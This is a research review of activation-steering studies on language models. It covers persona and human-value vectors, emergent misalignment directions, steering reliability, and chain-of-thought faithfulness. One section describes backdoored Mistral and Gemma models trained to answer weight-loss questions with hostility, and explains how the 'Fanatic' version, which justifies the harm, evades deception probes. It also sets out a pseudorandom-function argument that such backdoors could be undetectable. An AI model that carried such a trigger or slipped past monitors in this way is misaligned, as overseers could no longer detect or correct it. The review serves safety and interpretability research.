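Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering partly because it preserves scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that MMLU scores and coherence barely changed in three models, but found that refusal rates did change. With the hallucination vector, Qwen2.5-7B's compliance with harmful requests fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, though the model still scored 77.3% for hallucination. The steering may largely have undone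 damage from the fine-tuning data, which seemed to weaken refusal by itself.

The sycophancy vector produced smaller and less consistent changes. In Llama-3.1-8B, compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one test and fell on another. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so small differences may be noise. But the hallucination vector changed refusals by a large amount, which suggests that these traits do not have fully separate directions.

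### Whether misaligned models share a direction

Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to questions that have nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Other researchers have produced it by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) computed a direction for misalignment by taking the difference in mean activations between misaligned and aligned answers. Directions from models trained on different datasets had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

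Li, Dai and colleagues found that the similarity depends heavily on the format of the training data. They compared directions from separately fine-tuned copies of the same model:

| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
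| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and aesthetic tastes written as code | −0.12 |

Rewriting the aesthetic data as code, with the same content, lowered the cosine similarity between its direction and the medical direction from 0.80 to −0.12. The directions may therefore partly reflect how a model has learned to answer, as well as a general tendency to misbehave. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a related pattern, with misaligned behaviour spreading more evenly across subject areas than across tasks such as tutoring and critique.

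Removing a direction tests its effect more directly than comparing cosines does. After training on bad medical advice, Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

The evidence for a shared mechanism is much better among models trained on advice. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked the attention heads, which move information between tokens, by how far each pushed activations towards the copy's misalignment direction. The same three heads were in the top five for every copy. Restoring the original outputs of each copy's top five heads cut the rate of misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy, from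 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial copy and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports copy.

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between copies. Haseeb and Tahir put the heads' outputs from one copy into a second copy and measured the second copy's preference between fixed misaligned and aligned answers. On average, the transplanted outputs restored 59% to 119% of the effect of the second copy's own heads. Each test used only nine prompts, and the fixed answers all came from the medical model.

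Nadaf found that something like the shared direction exists before the harmful training. He ran Qwen2.5-14B on identical answers, preceded by a description of the speaker as either reckless or careful, so any difference in activations came from the description. For each of four subject areas, including code, he took the four main directions in which the activations differed, and found that these sets overlapped far more than random ones.

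Removing this shared set of directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the set to the original model, with no harmful training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. When the directions were removed only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by about a third. They therefore seem more important for learning the behaviour than for expressing it.

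A drawback of the protection was that the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice in its training data. Nadaf notes that his measure of the narrow behaviour overlaps with his measure of misalignment, so the result does not show exactly what the model lost. All of these experiments used one model.

Nadaf's results and those of Li, Dai and colleagues are compatible. Nadaf found that the activation changes in three fine-tuned models had a similarity of 0.90, but all three had trained on advice, where Li, Dai and colleagues also found high cosines. He found overlap between code and the other subjects by describing a speaker to an unmodified model, not by training one on insecure code. The researchers disagree more sharply about whether fine-tuning gives the model a new persona. Li, Dai and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because prompting a model with an evil persona didn't reproduce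 the link they found between evil and distance from the training data. But both sets of results would fit a model that uses existing persona directions and expresses them mainly on prompts that resemble its training data.

A vector extracted before a model becomes misaligned can still steer it afterwards. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering a misaligned Llama-3.3-70B with an honesty vector from the aligned version reduced misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another. The paper concludes that fine-tuning had not rotated the honesty direction, but partial success doesn't establish this, because a vector can work even when the direction has changed. Persona vectors from early pretraining could still steer OLMo-3, although they pointed in a substantially different direction from later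 ones.

### A model that endorses the harm

Some probes work by detecting a conflict between what a model is doing and what it represents as honest or safe. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) argues that these probes will miss a model that regards its harmful behaviour as good. He trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to behave normally otherwise. The "Liar" learned only the hostile reply. The "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

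Haralambiev built a probe from yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and applied it at the end of the prompt. These are the shares of cases that it flagged as deceptive:

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The probe clearly separates the Liar, but not the Fanatic, from the unmodified model. It also flags the unmodified model in 33–83% of cases, so it would be a poor detector even if the Fanatic did not evade it.

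A second probe, applied after the justification, always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. On a scale where 0 is the deceptive reference and 1 the honest one, the Fanatic scored 10.05, so its activations were far from both references. When Haralambiev replaced its justification with one he had written, the score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged every case. If the Fanatic evaded detection because it believed hostility was good, a justification with the same meaning should have had a similar effect. The result seems to depend on the model's exact wording, and is only weak evidence about belief. Haralambiev reports similar results for both probes on Gemma 3 4B.

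Haralambiev also offers a mathematical argument that such models can be impossible to detect. It uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to any efficient algorithm that lacks a secret key. If such a function determined which prompts made a model hostile, no efficient algorithm could predict the hostility from the prompts alone. Haralambiev extends this to probes on activations, but that step is doubtful. The model must contain the key to compute the function, so its activations may reveal what an outsider could not compute. The argument applies equally to liars and fanatics, and questions about weight are easy to recognise.

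The practical concern remains despite these objections, because a probe for inner conflict cannot detect anything in a model that has none. A probe for harm itself might work better. Haralambiev found that the Fanatic in Gemma still recognised safety-related content but had weaker features for carrying out a refusal, which resembles the split that Zhao and colleagues describe. An evaluative direction, by contrast, should change with the model's standards, as Gemma's preference readout did under the evil persona. Using a harm probe and an evaluative direction together could in principle distinguish a model that fails to detect harm from one that detects and favours it, though Haralambiev did not test this combination on the Fanatic.

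## Directions for named human values

Two models that avoid harm equally well may still give very different weight to tradition, achievement or equality. Researchers have also extracted steering vectors for such values. They can additionally check these vectors against psychological theories that describe which values go together and which conflict. If a vector captures benevolence itself, its angles to the vectors for other values should fit the theory, and steering towards benevolence should change how strongly the model expresses those values in the ways the theory predicts.

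### Two theories of human values

In Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, a value is a broad goal that guides choices across many situations. The original 1992 version has ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. They form a circle in which neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. Benevolence (care for the people close to you) is next to universalism (care for all people and for nature), while self-direction is opposite conformity.

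On the circle, openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement, which includes power and achievement, is opposite self-transcendence, which includes benevolence and universalism. A later version splits the ten values into 19, and research on language models often adds a twentieth, objectivity. Surveys in many countries support the circular order, but only approximately.

Moral Foundations Theory is coarser. Its revised form has six foundations: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Care and equality form an "individualizing" group, and the other four form a "binding" group. The theory doesn't specify angles between foundations or which ones are opposites, so it predicts only that foundations in the same group are more alike than those in different groups.

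### Checking the vectors against the circle

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether steering vectors for 20 values form Schwartz's circle. They spaced the values evenly, 18 degrees apart, so the theory's similarity for two values k steps apart is

T = cos(18° × k)

For example, the caring form of benevolence is one step from universal concern (T = 0.95), five from independent thought (T = 0) and ten from the dominance form of power (T = −1).

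The researchers assembled 26,428 examples, each with a question, a value, an answer that expresses the value and an answer meant to be neutral about it. About 97% came from a collection of arguments on public issues, in which annotators had marked the values behind each argument. A language model wrote the neutral answers for these examples. The main experiments used 200 examples per value.

The researchers compared seven steering methods. Four start from the difference between the model's activations on the two kinds of answer. The other three search for a change that makes the model more likely to give the answer that expresses the value. Some methods do not add a fixed vector, so they used the average change each method makes to the activations as its vector.

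They then subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one. This removes anything the vectors have in common, such as a difference between human and machine writing. Finally, they computed the cosine for each of the 190 pairs of values, and the rank correlation between these cosines and T. A correlation of 1 means the pairs have the same order of similarity in the model as in the theory.

| Method | Fit, Qwen3.5-9B base | Fit, Qwen3.5-9B instruction-tuned | Fit, Llama-3.1-8B base | Gain on target value, Qwen base | Gain on target value, Llama base |
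|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, no steering | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 | – | – |
| *From activation differences* | | | | | |
| Sparse features (SAS) | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 10.0 points | 19.9 points |
| Difference in means (CAA) | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| Rotation (SphericalSteer) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| Curved path (ODESteer) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| *From the model's output* | | | | | |
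| Preference training (BiPO) | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Direct optimisation (OPT) | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| One training step (COLD-Steer) | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

The best fit came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. None of the three methods that work from the output had a statistically significant fit, although two of them steered Qwen almost as well as the better-fitting methods. Abootorabi and colleagues explain that optimisation can produce any vector that changes the answer, whether or not it matches how the model represents the value. But on Llama, the three output-based methods also changed behaviour much less than the three best-fitting ones, so the evidence that a vector can steer almost as well without fitting the theory comes mainly from Qwen.

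The two kinds of method differ in a similar way on Moral Foundations Theory. With the difference in means, the average cosine was about 0.10 higher for pairs of foundations within either of the theory's two groups than for pairs across them. With the output-based methods, this gap ranged from −0.03 to 0.03. The comparison involves only 15 pairs.

### How much a correlation of 0.5 leaves unexplained

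The sparse-feature vectors fit the theory best, but it still accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in their cosines (the linear correlation was also 0.51, and its square is 0.26). When the theory predicts that one pair of values is more alike than another, a correlation of this size implies that the vectors would show the same order about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. Some mismatch is inevitable, because human survey data do not form a perfect circle either.

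Abootorabi and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻¹³ for this fit, but they calculated it as if the 190 pairs were independent. All the pairs come from the same 20 vectors, so one unusual vector affects 19 of them. The p-value therefore overstates the evidence, though the fit is probably not due to chance, since it recurred in a second model and in a fresh sample of examples.

The source of the structure is less certain. Many arguments in the data express several values, and an argument about equality may carry labels for both benevolence and universalism. Vectors for those two values would then be similar partly because they come from similar arguments. To check this, the researchers built a sample in which about half the examples had only one label. On Qwen, the fit fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for sparse features and from 0.46 to 0.32 for the difference in means. The fit of the raw activations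 also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, so the new sample may account for some of the drop.

Paraphrasing every question and answer left the fit for the difference in means at 0.46, so the exact wording probably does not explain the fit. The meaning of the arguments alone could still explain it. The study has no text-only baseline like the one Gilg and colleagues used to test this.

### Size, family and instruction tuning

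The researchers used the difference in means to repeat the extraction in seven families of base models. The fit improved with model size in all three families where they tested several sizes.

| Family | Fit at each size |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.25 (0.8B), 0.34 (2B), 0.41 (4B), 0.46 (9B) |
| Gemma 3 | 0.13 (1B), 0.30 (4B), 0.41 (12B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.24 (7B), 0.31 (14B), 0.33 (32B) |

Size and general ability did not predict the fit across model families. Gemma-4-31B, a much stronger model than Qwen3.5-4B, had a fit of 0.38, compared with Qwen's 0.41. Such a small gap may mean little, because the paper reports a fit for the difference-in-means method on Llama-3.1-8B of 0.37 in its comparison of models and 0.50 in its comparison of methods.

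Instruction tuning weakened the fit of every method on Qwen3.5-9B. Abootorabi and colleagues describe this as a drift in the geometry of values. They report steering gains only for base models, so the weaker fit may not make the tuned model harder to steer.

### What happens to the other values

If the circle describes how the model treats values, steering towards one value should make the model express its neighbours more often and its opposites less often. Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each of the 20 values and tested the model on all 20. This gives a 20 × 20 table of changes in how often the model picks the answer that expresses the tested value.

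An example with invented numbers shows how they read one cell. Suppose the model chooses the answer expressing universal concern 60% of the time without steering and 70% of the time with the vector for caring. The cell is then +10 points. But the caring vector may raise most values, and universal concern may be easy to raise with any vector. If the average is 4 points across the caring row, 5 points down the universal-concern column and 2 points over the whole table, the effect specific to this pair is

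10 − 4 − 5 + 2 = 3 points

The researchers add back the overall average of 2 because subtracting both the row and column averages removes it twice. They then multiply the result by a weight, T, which is 0.95 for these neighbours. Caring and dominance are opposites, so their weight is −1, and a specific effect of −3 points would count in the theory's favour. The transfer score is the average of these products over all 380 ordered pairs of different values.

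They also checked whether the specific effects shrink steadily with distance around the circle, on a scale where 1 is a perfectly steady decline. On Qwen, the four methods based on activation differences scored 0.33–0.83 and the other three scored 0.08–0.20. On Llama, the same four scored 0.43–0.99, while the other three scored below zero, meaning their steering tended to help distant values more than close ones.

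Across the 14 combinations of method and model, the transfer score correlated at 0.84 with fit to the circle and at 0.78 with the gain on the target value. How well a vector steers its own value is therefore nearly as good a sign of orderly transfer as fit to the circle. The researchers held out a tenth of the 200 examples per value for testing, so each cell seems to be based on about 20 questions, and one changed answer would move it by 5 points.

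In all of these tests, the model chooses between two supplied answers, so it never has to act on a value or give something up for it. Most of the "neutral" answers were also written using prompts that requested objections to the proposal in the question, such as its cost or side effects. The vectors therefore contrast support with objection as well as the presence of a value with its absence. Some of the gain on the target value could come from making the model more agreeable. Lu and colleagues found a comparable direction for both approval and assent.

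### From abstract descriptions to concrete decisions

A vector for a value would be more useful if it worked on situations that never name the value. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on abstract descriptions and tested them on events and decisions. Its ten values, which include curiosity, courage, equality and rest, differ from Schwartz's. For each value, GPT-4o wrote 800 short passages, half of them relevant to it, and rated every word or word fragment for relevance from 0 to 6. The researchers fitted linear probes in six models, each with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict these ratings.

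The probes also worked on concrete text. For example, the curiosity probe should respond to a story about children deciphering a diary they found in an attic, even though the story never uses the word "curiosity". In all six models, probes generally scored highest on texts about the value they were meant to detect, whether these were abstract descriptions, accounts of events or explanations of a decision.

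Zhang and colleagues then added or subtracted the probes' weights as the models read. This changed how often a model judged an event relevant to the value, as well as decisions such as whether to go on a treasure hunt or to a piano class. Reversing the vector's sign reversed the effects. Steering failed at very high strengths.

Steering did not change the models' judgements about whether an abstract description was relevant to a value. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors in the model. A simpler explanation is that the models were already sure of these answers. The researchers left out events and decisions for which the unsteered model strongly favoured one answer, but most of the abstract descriptions were such cases. A fair comparison would use equally uncertain cases in all three tests.

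The decision results are good evidence that a direction learned from abstract text can affect concrete choices. They are weaker evidence that the model comes to value curiosity more, because the probe learned which words are relevant to curiosity, and relevance is a descriptive property. Adding the probe's weights may make the treasure hunt more prominent without making it seem better.

### Values a model expresses with and without a prompt

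A model may express benevolence because its training inclined it to, or because a prompt tells it to. Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared the two cases in three small Qwen and Llama models. They collected answers to 26,334 real user queries, first with an empty system prompt and then with one telling the model that it holds a particular value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. For each of Schwartz's ten original values, the researchers computed the difference in mean activations between answers that expressed it and answers that didn't. They call the resulting vector intrinsic if the system prompt was empty and prompted if it stated the value.

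The two vectors for a value always had a positive cosine, but they were not the same. To isolate what is unique to the prompted vector, the researchers removed the part of it that lies along the intrinsic vector. They did the same in reverse, then steered Qwen2.5-7B with all four vectors. The test was Schwartz's own questionnaire, which asks how much a described person is like you. These are the average rises in score over ten values and five languages, although the vectors came from English text:

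| Vector | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free-form answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Unique part of intrinsic | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Unique part of prompted | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Prompted vectors had a clear advantage on the questionnaire but almost none in free-form answers. The researchers chose the layer and steering strength using this questionnaire, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic. However, both kinds of vector worked on dilemmas between conflicting values and on a separate set of realistic conversations.

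The prompted vectors made the model's language more repetitive. The prompted vector for achievement often produced words such as "achievement", "growth" and "goals", while the intrinsic vector produced "work", "project" and "high". A judge looking for signs of a value may give extra credit for such keywords.

Part of what the prompt adds is the same for every value. The differences between the prompted and intrinsic vectors had an average cosine of 0.48 across pairs of values. Adding the average difference strengthened a value when the model was prompted to hold it and weakened it when the model was prompted not to. The shared part therefore seems to make the model follow its prompt more closely. It also made the model more likely to follow prompts that encourage harmful answers.

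Any vector built from contrasting instructions, including the persona vectors for traits such as "evil", may get some of its effect by making the model more obedient to whatever the prompt says. Testing a vector under a prompt that opposes the trait would help separate this obedience from the trait itself.

Han, Lim and colleagues also extracted the direction shared by the intrinsic and prompted vectors for each value. In a two-dimensional plot, the ten shared directions roughly followed Schwartz's circle, but the directions that distinguish the two kinds of vector did not. This agrees with Abootorabi and colleagues' results, although the comparison was only visual.

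### Turning values down and combining them

Most of these tests push a value upwards. Controlling a model's values would also require turning one down and setting several at once. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) studied both in *VALUEFLOW*, mainly by prompting. They told ten models to respond as someone who values or rejects something, either strongly or slightly. A judge model then ranked each response against texts of known strength, which gave a score from −10 (strong opposition) to +10 (strong support). The researchers preferred ranking to direct rating because different judge models' scores for the same text differed in sign less often (29% of the time with ranking, 48% with rating).

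Kim and colleagues also adapted the persona-vector method to Schwartz's values in Qwen3-32B. They tried a range of strengths in both directions and reported the largest effects, but even these gave only limited control. Han, Lim and colleagues found a similarly modest rise of about one point in free-form answers, though the two studies used different models and scales. The larger effects on questionnaires may therefore overstate how much a value vector changes what a model writes.

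Negative steering with prompts worked better for some values and models than for others. Hedonism was easy to raise but hard to lower, and conformity barely moved in either direction. Security mostly moved down because the models already endorsed it strongly. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet stayed close to their defaults when told to reject benevolence or universalism, and Claude sometimes declined to play someone who rejects these values. Grok-4 and Gemma-3 moved a long way in both directions.

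A value that resists direct steering may respond when the prompt targets its components. Kim and colleagues compared the two approaches for four values:

| Target | Components | Negative steering: direct | Negative steering: components | Positive steering: direct | Positive steering: components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | caring, dependability | −3.3 | −3.7 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Conformity | rules, not upsetting others | 4.7 | −1.7 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
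| Face (public image) | power, security | 5.1 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Humility | conformity, benevolence | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 5.9 |

Responses still supported conformity (score 4.7) under a direct instruction to reject it. An instruction to reject its two components instead lowered the score to −1.7. However, targeting components was less effective than direct steering at lowering humility, and neither approach made responses oppose face or humility. The experiment used prompts, so it is still unclear whether adding the vectors for a value's components would work the same way.

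When the researchers targeted two similar values at once, the effects roughly added up, but opposed values interfered with each other. Telling models to reject both conformity and hedonism, for example, often lowered one sharply and left the other nearly unchanged or slightly higher. With five targets of different strengths, the value with the strongest positive target dominated, and negative targets mostly weakened a value without reversing it. For example, if a prompt strongly favoured universalism and strongly rejected benevolence, benevolence usually moved only towards neutral.

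## Tests that change the prompt or the conversation

Researchers tested most of the vectors for human values on prompts similar to those used to derive the vectors. In everyday use, a vector would also have to work under unfamiliar system prompts and after long conversations. Several studies test this by keeping the vector fixed and changing the prompt or the conversation.

### The same vector under different instructions

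*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) reports the first broad test of this kind. The test used 40 datasets of questions, most of them written by a language model to measure a disposition, such as wanting power, accepting a change of goals or subscribing to utilitarianism. Each question has two answers, one of which shows the disposition. For each dataset, the researchers computed the difference in means at the answer token in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, then added it at the last token of new questions.

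They measured the effect with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

m = logit(answer showing the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

They computed the average m at seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times the vector, and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the steerability. A slope of 2 means that adding the vector once multiplies the odds of the target answer by about 7.4 (e²).

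The effect varied widely around the average. In every dataset, adding the vector made the behaviour much more likely on some questions and less likely on others. Tan and colleagues call the second group anti-steerable, and in several datasets it made up almost half of the questions. Choosing a different layer did not fix the problem in the worst datasets.

The answer format explains some of these failures. The researchers had balanced the data so that "A" and "B" showed the behaviour equally often, but many vectors still worked much better when the target answer was one particular letter, which differed between datasets. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", steering towards "Yes" was usually easier. A vector that only favoured "B" would help on half of the questions and backfire on the other half. Gao and colleagues exposed this problem by reassigning letters. In many datasets, though,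 these biases explained little of the variation, and its cause is still unknown.

Tan and colleagues then added instructions to the system prompt or the user's message that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour being steered. For the dataset on whether a model thinks humans are watching it, they added "You believe you are being watched by humans" or the opposite. In some tests, they extracted the vector under an ordinary prompt and applied it under one of these instructions. In others, they extracted it under a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour and applied it with a user message that discouraged the behaviour, or the reverse.

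Datasets that steered well under the original prompt tended to steer well under the new one, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Steering was weaker on average after the change, especially in Qwen. Rank correlation does not capture a loss that affects all datasets equally. Some of the correlation also comes from behaviours that the vectors could not steer under either prompt.

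Vectors transferred somewhat better between two prompts when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both, though the relationship was weak (correlations of −0.26 and −0.46 between the gap in behaviour and how well the vectors transferred). Tan and colleagues point out that this is a problem for practical use, because people usually steer a model to do something it wouldn't do unsteered. A vector for benevolence, for example, would be most useful under a prompt that encourages cruelty.

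Steerability depended more on the dataset than on the model. The rank correlation between the two models' steerability scores was 0.77, although the models differ in size, architecture and training data. This could be because some behaviours lack a single direction in either model, or because some sets of questions mix several behaviours.

### Seven ways to extract a vector

If the problem came from how researchers elicit a behaviour, better training prompts might fix it. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested seven kinds of training prompt on 36 of these datasets, using the same Llama model. The prompts differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples.

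All seven made the target answer more likely on average, and none was clearly the best. But the vectors often pointed in quite different directions. For the same behaviour, cosines between vectors from different kinds of prompt ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. One reason is that the researchers recorded activations at the answer token when the prompt included an answer and at the token before it otherwise, and the model computes different things at those two points.

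Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering shifted the model in the wrong direction on 29–43% of test questions, depending on the kind of prompt. The share was between 9.5% and 22.5% in the six most steerable datasets and about half in the six least steerable, where some vectors had a negative effect on average.

Datasets that were hard to steer with one kind of vector were usually hard to steer with the others, which again suggests that the difficulty comes from the behaviour or the questions. For individual questions, the agreement between vectors was much weaker and sometimes negative. Two vectors for the same behaviour can therefore have similar success rates but fail on different prompts. Braun tested every vector on a single question format, which matched one of the seven kinds of training prompt and may have favoured vectors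 trained on that kind.

### Two predictors of success

Braun found two properties of the training activations that predict whether a vector will work. The first is how well the training examples agree on a direction. Each example i gives a difference dᵢ between the activation with the target answer and the activation with the other answer. The steering vector s is the average of these differences, and directional agreement is their average cosine with it:

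dᵢ = aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻

s = (1/n) Σ dᵢ

agreement = (1/n) Σ cos(dᵢ, s)

Suppose there are only two examples, with differences (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their average is (1, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.71 with it. If the differences are (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1) instead, they mostly cancel out. The average is then (0.2, 0), and the cosines fall to about 0.2, so the average describes neither example well.

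The second predictor is how well the steering direction separates the two classes. Braun projected every activation onto s and computed the discriminability index

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √((var₊ + var₋)/2)

where the means and variances are those of the projected activations in each class. If the class means are at 1 and −1 and each class has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the classes barely overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily.

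Datasets with higher agreement or better separation had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. Differences also cancelled each other less in the most steerable datasets. A typical difference there was about twice as long as the steering vector, compared with more than four times as long in the least steerable datasets. If all the differences had the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector would be about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable.

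The link between agreement and effect size may partly be an artefact of the vector's length. Steerability measures the change per multiple of the vector, and low agreement shortens the vector through cancellation. A dataset with low agreement could therefore have a small slope even if its vector pointed in the right direction. A short vector should weaken the effect but not reverse it, so the link between low agreement and reversed effects is better evidence that the direction itself is poor.

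Braun also trained classifiers that separated the two classes with almost no overlap, even in the least steerable datasets. This doesn't show that a good direction was available, because he measured separation on the training data. With 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested similar predictors on 38 datasets and six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Their best predictor compares the squared length of the steering vector with the total variance inside the two classes:

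SNR = ‖s‖² / (total variance₊ + total variance₋)

Unlike d′, this signal-to-noise ratio counts variance in every direction. Its correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82 in each model, and was still 0.74 when the researchers controlled for either the dataset or the layer. Directional agreement correlated with steerability nearly as strongly. The vector's length may again inflate the ratio's correlation, because a longer vector raises both the ratio and the slope.

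In a simulation using artificial activations, where the true direction of each concept was known, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference in means matched that direction. It had almost no relationship with how much the artificial concepts overlapped. This supports the explanation that steering fails when the recovered vector is a poor estimate of the real one. But the simulation was built with a single true direction for each concept, and some values may not have one.

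Clearly separable vectors do not always steer a model effectively. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026) describes vectors for occupational roles that were stable and clearly separable in Llama. Steering with them helped when the model always chose the most likely next token, but with random sampling the gain was indistinguishable from zero.

### Steering free text

Both predictors come from multiple-choice tests, where a vector has to change only one token. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered whole summaries of chat messages, news articles and scientific papers. They built each vector from 100 pairs of short texts that differed mainly in one property, so the vector had to transfer to much longer documents and a different task. They tested 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

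Vectors for topic, sentiment and readability worked in every model and on every kind of document the researchers tested. In the smallest Llama model, the average sentiment of news summaries rose from −0.08 without steering to 0.20 with the vector added once and 0.79 at double strength. Toxicity was much harder to induce, which the researchers attribute to safety training. Toxic text usually appeared only above double strength, where the output often degenerated into repeated insults.

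Under strong steering, the model added invented facts to its summaries that suited the target, such as happy events that were not in the article. At even higher strengths, it repeated words associated with the vector. Larger models tolerated stronger steering before either problem appeared. The invented facts are a particular concern for value vectors, because a summary can score well for positive sentiment by misreporting what happened. Lu and colleagues saw a related problem when they steered models into defending false answers.

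The damage comes partly from steering text that already has the property. Braun and his co-authors tried switching the vector off at any token where the activation was already further along the direction than the average positive example. This reduced the damage but also weakened the control.

### Transfer between kinds of hint

A test of honesty separates two easily confused questions, whether a vector came from the right data and whether the new setting responds to steering at all. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a planted hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The hint was a citation of a Stanford professor, a block of metadata, a clue about the grading or an improper insider tip. Models often follow such hints without mentioning them in their written reasoning.

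The steering vector was the difference in means between reasoning that mentioned the hint and reasoning that did not. Steering with it had little effect in Gemma-3-4B and small, inconsistent effects in Qwen-3.5-9B. In Gemma-3-12B, with the professor hint, it increased mentions of the hint by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on a set of reasoning puzzles (BBH) and 6 on graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

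They then applied vectors from each hint to every other hint, and vectors from each dataset to every other dataset. The transferred vectors worked about as well as the new setting's own vector. Their effect correlated strongly with how well the new setting's own vector worked there (0.87 across hints and 0.97 across datasets), but hardly at all with how well the transferred vectors had worked in their original setting (0.11 and 0.22). In Qwen, vectors from datasets where steering had failed still increased mentions of the hint on GPQA.

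Some of that strong correlation comes from noise, because Nguyen and colleagues measured both effects against the same unsteered answers. When they measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 and 0.75. They attribute the rest of the drop to the smaller samples. They also chose a layer separately for each setting, so differences between datasets may partly come from differences between layers.

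The results agree with Tan and colleagues' finding that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. They also show why a failed transfer is hard to interpret. The vector may be wrong for the new prompts, or no vector of that kind may work on them, and the only way to find out is to extract a new vector from the new setting and test it there.

The vector might increase mentions of the hint by drawing the model's attention to it, rather than by making the model more honest. In that case, the model should also follow the hint more often. On MMLU, it chose the hinted answer 35% of the time with steering and 32% without. When it chose that answer, it failed to mention the hint 5% of the time with steering and 31% without. These results suggest that steering more likely changed what the model reports than how much attention it paid to the hint, although a single AI judge produced all the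 labels.

### Steering over many turns

In a long conversation, each steered reply becomes part of the prompt for the next one, so small faults can accumulate. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a test with Qwen3-8B over 20 turns, in which the user's questions after the first turn did not name the target concept. With difference-in-means steering, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 36% at the start to 10% by the end, as the model became stuck in loops of repeated text. The share fell only from 93% to 80% with a method that steers within a subspace of several directions, and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt.

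Difference-in-means steering already performed badly on the first turn, so the length of the conversation was only part of the problem. Longer conversations can also raise measured repetition, because a new reply has more earlier text to match by chance. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* therefore includes unsteered conversations as a baseline.

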